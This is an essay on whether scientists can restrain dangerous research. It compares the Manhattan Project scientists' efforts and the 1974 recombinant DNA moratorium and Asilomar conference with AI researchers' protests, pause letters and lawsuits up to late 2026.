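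In Wellerstein's account, the decisive push came from Britain. A British committee concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, and sent a report. The American chairman didn't share it. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush, the most powerful scientific administrator in Washington. Bush took fission research away from the original committee and had moved it into production by late 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb much, because another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. MIRI's summary of Grace's report likewise finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

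Wellerstein is convincing about the letter, but worried scientists still did a great deal to start the bomb programme. The British committee grew out of a memorandum that two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in March 1940. They had calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The estimate was much too low, but most physicists had been thinking in tons. It also gave officials a number to check, whereas Einstein had been able to tell Roosevelt only that a bomb was conceivable. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb too, and argued that the best defence was to threaten Germany with the same weapon.

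Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. If Wellerstein is right, Einstein regretted the letter more than its effect warranted.

### Trying to stop the bomb in 1945

By the spring of 1945, the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about what would come next. In June a committee led by James Franck, with Szilárd among its members, warned the War Department that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the prospects for international control. Its report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration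 likely to end the war. The Franck Report had more influence later. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces the school of thought that favoured controlling nuclear weapons back to the report.

In July about seventy scientists signed a petition by Szilárd. It asked Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them, a milder request than Sotala makes it sound. Groves held the petition until 1 August, and the War Department then filed it away. Belfield blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, for keeping it from Truman, but Groves was more responsible for the delay. The order to attack had gone out on 25 July, so the petition would probably have come too late even if Truman had read it.

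*Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022) discusses a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence. Their main example besides Szilárd is Niels Bohr, who tried in 1944 to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed, but a month later he and Churchill privately decided to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance. Burja and Lerangis conclude that expertise, prestige and access aren't enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker".

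Scientists' influence did not depend only on official power. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* recounts how scientists with no official power successfully lobbied Congress after the war for civilian control of atomic energy. Bush had far more authority than Szilárd or Bohr, but he pressed for international control and failed. Luck also played a part. Szilárd had arranged to get a memorandum to Roosevelt in April 1945, but Roosevelt died before it reached him.

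A commenter on Langosco's post suggested a simpler explanation, that scientists get their way when governments already want something similar. This fits the history of the bomb well. In 1941 scientists were offering a weapon to a government on the edge of war. By 1945 that government had spent $2 billion on the bomb, and scientists were asking it to hold the weapon back. The commenter added that officials regarded the physicists as experts on building the bomb but had no particular reason to defer to them about using it.

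### Were they in a race?

Belfield argues that the scientists' original reason for building the bomb was mistaken. Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942 because its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years and the war economy needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans kept racing even though they had no serious rival. Belfield thinks the race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, because Congress would hardly have spent 0.4% of national income on them in peacetime. He suggests that countries might have found it easier to agree on controls if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

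His other main case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and Ellsberg was one of many analysts who worked frantically on the problem. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

In 1939 the bomb's builders had good reason to fear a German bomb, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists were among the best in the world. Belfield agrees that joining the project was defensible then. After June 1942 that fear was mistaken, but a physicist at Los Alamos had no way to find out. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, judges the intelligence effort against Germany a success, but the best evidence came only in November 1944, when investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little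 the Germans had achieved.

Rotblat heard this at around the same time. One commenter on Belfield's post wrote that everyone else at Los Alamos had access to the same information, which seems doubtful given the trouble officials took to keep him quiet. But by 8 May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had surrendered, and the scientists kept working. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't left, and that people there hadn't been considering it. Fear of a German bomb explains why people joined much better than it explains why they stayed. Belfield accepts that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it, and notes that the United States didn't slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

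Another commenter accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that even an unlikely Nazi bomb would have been terrible enough to justify building the American one. Rabi made the same argument to Fermi in 1939. It's a good reason to start a bomb project, but it gets weaker each year that people look for a rival's factories and don't find any.

Belfield's choice of cases is also a problem, because assuming that a rival is behind can be a mistake too. He himself mentions that American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb, when it took four years. He replied to this criticism that he was telling a cautionary tale and didn't know which error was more common.

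### Protests by AI researchers

Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares today's AI researchers with the Manhattan Project scientists, who he says saw the dangers of their work early but "felt impotent" to limit it. He is right that people in both groups have built a technology while warning about it. But he overstates how widespread the worry was at Los Alamos, and AI researchers have sometimes had much more power over their employers than the Manhattan Project scientists had over theirs.

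The clearest example came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was powerful because OpenAI couldn't have replaced nearly all its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But the employees were overruling the board of a non-profit that was supposed to put the safe development of AI ahead of profit, not protesting about the dangers of AI. A threat like this will lose force if AI systems take over much of the research.

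Daniel Kokotajlo acted alone at first and won a narrower change. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released most former employees from them and said it wouldn't take back their shares. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for protection for staff who raise concerns about risks. Unlike a well-known 2023 letter, it didn't ask for a halt to AI development. OpenAI carried on with its research, but its former employees, unlike Rotblat, were freer to explain why they had left.

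Refusing military work has had less effect. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with armed forces. Google did not, and in February 2025 it dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. In 2018 Google did let a contract lapse after thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Belfield believes that researchers' opposition has meaningfully slowed America's move towards autonomous weapons. Maven is weak evidence for that, because the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

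## Did the pause on recombinant DNA research work, and could AI researchers repeat it?

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and almost everyone did. Szilárd had failed to get that kind of agreement from the French in 1939. The moratorium led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. People looking for ways to handle the risks of AI sometimes cite the moratorium as a success.

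### The experiment Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals and can make human cells in a dish cancerous. It has only a few genes, so it was a convenient place to look for one that causes cancer. David Jackson, in his laboratory, was trying to join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student whom Sotala doesn't mention, planned to put the combined ring into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, and Mertz could see whether they also used them.

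*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, or passed their new genes to other gut bacteria, they might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Most biologists believed the laboratory strain could no longer live outside the laboratory, but microbiologists worried it might still come into contact with related bacteria in the gut.

Sotala's essay dates the experiments to 1972, but his sources give 1971, 1973 and 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs the order of events from letters and interviews. Mertz described her plan in the summer of 1971, at a course Robert Pollack taught at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Pollack was appalled and contacted Berg. Jackson joined the two DNAs that October, Berg suspended the work that winter, and early in 1972 he assured Pollack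 that his laboratory would not put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Pollack therefore objected before the hybrid DNA existed, whereas Sotala says he objected once the preparations were complete. The later dates probably refer to the wider controversy.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg never meant to put the DNA into bacteria. This must be wrong, since Berg recalled that Pollack objected to putting it into bacteria.

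Berg saw no danger at first. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40, and that it had even got into early batches of polio vaccine, without apparent harm. But none of the colleagues he consulted could tell him the risk was zero. Mertz had made up her mind within about a week. She later said she didn't want to be responsible even for a one-in-10³⁰ chance of disaster.

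In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick together again, which made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms. Mertz used the method to make the SV40 hybrid and then sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria. But others could now do the experiment that she and Berg had given up.

### From one laboratory to a whole field

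In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Research Conference, a small specialist meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen had used EcoRI to join two antibiotic-resistance plasmids, and that the combined plasmid multiplied in *E. coli*. The audience was excited and then alarmed. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to make the letter public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard but that it would be prudent to take the possibility seriously. They asked for a study committee, and the Academy asked Berg to form one.

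Meanwhile scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," Berg told Time. His refusal, like Rotblat's and Wiener's, was weak because it bound only the person who made it. In April 1974 his committee decided to ask everyone to stop.

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

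- making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked only for careful thought before anyone joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, and other work could continue. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As a way to end the pause, they proposed that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee and that scientists from around the world meet early the next year.

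About 140 people came to Asilomar, most of them scientists, along with lawyers, officials and 16 journalists. On the last evening the lawyers explained what might happen to researchers and their institutions if an experiment hurt somebody. Berg thought this changed the outcome dramatically, because some scientists who had been inclined to carry on as before now wanted rules. The organisers drafted a statement overnight. They had hoped to avoid a vote, which they expected to lose, but when they held one, never more than five or six people voted against them.

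Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' (1975) *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the moratorium with levels of containment that grew stricter with the risk of the experiment. The lowest level required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. The riskier experiments also required bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

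The NIH issued detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. They weren't law, but researchers had to follow them to receive NIH money, and the NIH paid for the great majority of this research. The earlier moratorium had no such enforcement. It officially lasted about seven months, though James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, recalled waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted.

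### Did it work?

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, concluded that everyone observed the moratorium. David Baltimore (2017), one of the conference's organisers, wrote more cautiously in *Asilomar*, his slides for a talk, that nobody knew of a violation "except in the USSR". After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that recombinant DNA had been part of its biological weapons work. An appeal from prominent scientists could restrain colleagues who cared about their reputations, but it had little influence on a secret military programme.

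The dangers Berg's committee feared turned out to be almost nonexistent. Biologists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. So the pause probably prevented no epidemics, and its main benefits were side effects. Many of the biochemists entering the field had never handled dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn better habits.

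Grace also thinks the conference plausibly averted regulation, as many participants hoped it would. Congress considered several bills and passed none, but some local governments did act. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Scheffler (2025) argues that events like these enabled the commercial biotechnology industry instead of holding research back. If so, avoiding a federal law may have been less valuable than the scientists believed, although a law would have been harder to relax than the NIH guidelines, which the agency loosened repeatedly as evidence of safety came in.

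People still dispute whether the scientists should have known better in 1974. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, argued at the time that bacteria in the gut must already be picking up foreign DNA, and that if the new combinations gave them an advantage, such bacteria would be everywhere. Microbiologists also knew that mutant bacteria are usually feeble. Davis was largely right, but he was arguing from general principles, and hardly anyone had measured how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. Berg later agreed that they had overestimated the risks, but said that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he was less sure in 1977, when he told an interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had it to do over again.

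Berg's defence is convincing because the pause held back little research. It covered a small part of the field for a limited time, and further research could show whether the worry was justified. The fact that nobody could say the risk was zero would not be enough to justify a pause, since the same is true of most experiments.

It's much less clear that the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace asks readers to suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month on average. Halving the rate of escapes doubles the average wait for the first one, so the same procedures would add a delay of about a thousand years if escapes happened once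 in a thousand years. Imperfect containment can therefore be very valuable against a catastrophe, but only if escapes are already rare.

The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that the bacteria could survive on nutrients from wild *E. coli* that had burst open. This flaw did no known harm because the genes the bacteria carried were harmless.

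### Who decided, and what they left out

Cohen recalled that only he, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers at the end. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but then changed his mind. Lederberg's vote is more surprising, since Berg had consulted him before suspending the SV40 work in 1971. Cohen objected to the procedure, which authorised the organisers to write a statement after the meeting and call it the consensus, and he said that people who disagreed were afraid to speak. He had a point, because another participant, Robert Sinsheimer, complained that the final report differed significantly from the draft they had voted on. Most participants probably did support the guidelines, but voting by show of hands in front of the field's leading figures makes a majority look bigger than it is.

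Critics outside the conference objected instead to its narrow agenda and guest list. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Most of the scientists came from fields that stood to gain from the research, and nobody represented environmental interests. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they didn't. Even so, Hurlbut (2025) observes in *Taking responsibility* that people still hold the meeting up as a model of how scientists can govern themselves.

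Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference worked because it stuck to questions that scientists could answer. They were probably right that a broader meeting wouldn't have agreed on anything in three and a half days. But because of this narrow scope, the conference dealt with accidents, which turned out not to matter much, and put aside deliberate misuse, which Church thinks should have been the main worry.

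The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*, was much broader. The Science History Institute (2025) sponsored it with Rice and Stanford universities. It brought 300 people from six continents to the same site in February 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than a common set of rules. One opposed the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. People might have no defence against such organisms.

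### How similar is AI?

Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work on six features that might make such work look unlikely to succeed. Several of her judgements about AI have become outdated since 2015.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI, as Grace judged it in 2015 | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | New organisms, but mostly familiar kinds of harm | More novel, with outcomes such as government by non-humans | Much the same |
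| Scientific concern | Leaders of the field raised the alarm | AI researchers rarely led the effort | Dated: some of the most eminent now do |
| Complexity | Speculative, and spread over several disciplines | Not obviously simpler or harder | Still no agreed way to calculate the risk |
| Specificity of the remedy | Mostly useless if the danger wasn't real, except for laboratory safety | Mixed | Partly dated: companies use some safety methods in ordinary products |
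| Feedback | Little, and mistakes might be irreversible | Much the same | Partly dated: researchers can test working systems, but can't rehearse a catastrophe |
| Early action | None: the experiments were already possible | Work began fifteen years or more ahead | Dated: many researchers expect the danger within a few years |

Grace considered early action the biggest difference between the two cases, and that difference has largely disappeared. Judged only by these features, a pause on AI should look more achievable now than it did in 2015, but AI differs from recombinant DNA in other ways that matter more.

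The main obstacle to a similar pause in AI is that the companies building the most advanced systems are commercial rivals and work in more than one country. Their number is less of a problem. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that the small size of the recombinant DNA field made agreement easier in the 1970s, and only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI systems, far fewer than the laboratories that could have spliced genes in 1974.

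Commercial interests were weaker at the time of Asilomar, but they existed. According to Yi, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium both men had signed. When Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it. Boyer didn't co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. By 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a plasmid that the NIH hadn't yet certified, apparently by mistake. Berg advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved, but it is too late for AI researchers to do that.

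The biologists also gave up much less than an AI company would. They deferred two types of experiment and worked on something else in the meantime, whereas a company that stopped developing more capable models would be pausing its main business.

AI research is also funded differently. The NIH could withhold grants from almost any American laboratory that broke its guidelines, but the leading AI companies pay for their research with revenue and private investment. Rules might still work without control over funding. Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and Berg thought they did so more faithfully than most universities because their neighbours might have picketed them and shut them down. But the biotechnology companies were only agreeing to build safer laboratories, while a pause would require AI companies to stop work.

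People who do risky research are also poor judges of its risks. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack said he was free to worry because he didn't need the technique for his own work, and that he would probably have found a rationalisation if he had. An AI company deciding whether to pause has the same bias and far more money at stake.

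### Calls to pause AI

AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised it, and the participants drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. Several leaders of AI companies endorsed the principles, which was easy to do because they did not require anyone to stop any work.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Under the proposal, developers would use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts could audit, and governments would impose a pause if developers wouldn't stop voluntarily. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's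 standard textbook.

The pause didn't happen. That December, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* pointed out that Google had just announced its most capable model yet. The letter added to a public debate that was already growing, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had made millions of people notice AI a few months before the letter.

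The most important difference between the 1974 and 2023 letters is who signed them. Berg, Cohen and Boyer asked others to join them in giving up experiments they could have done themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that would have had to stop, didn't sign the 2023 letter. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

It was also harder to say when an AI pause should end. The biologists could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and they expected to relax their rules as they learned more. Six months was an arbitrary period, and AI researchers had no comparable test to show that it was safe to resume. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support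 and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. These conditions are a more sensible way to end a pause than a time limit, but the ban could be permanent if scientists never agree.

By early December 2026 the leading companies were still developing more capable models, and some campaigners had turned from persuasion to the courts. In November, Claims Journal reported that non-profits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. If the non-profits won, the companies would have to stop that development whether or not their researchers agreed, whereas the biologists of 1974 never had to try to force a halt.
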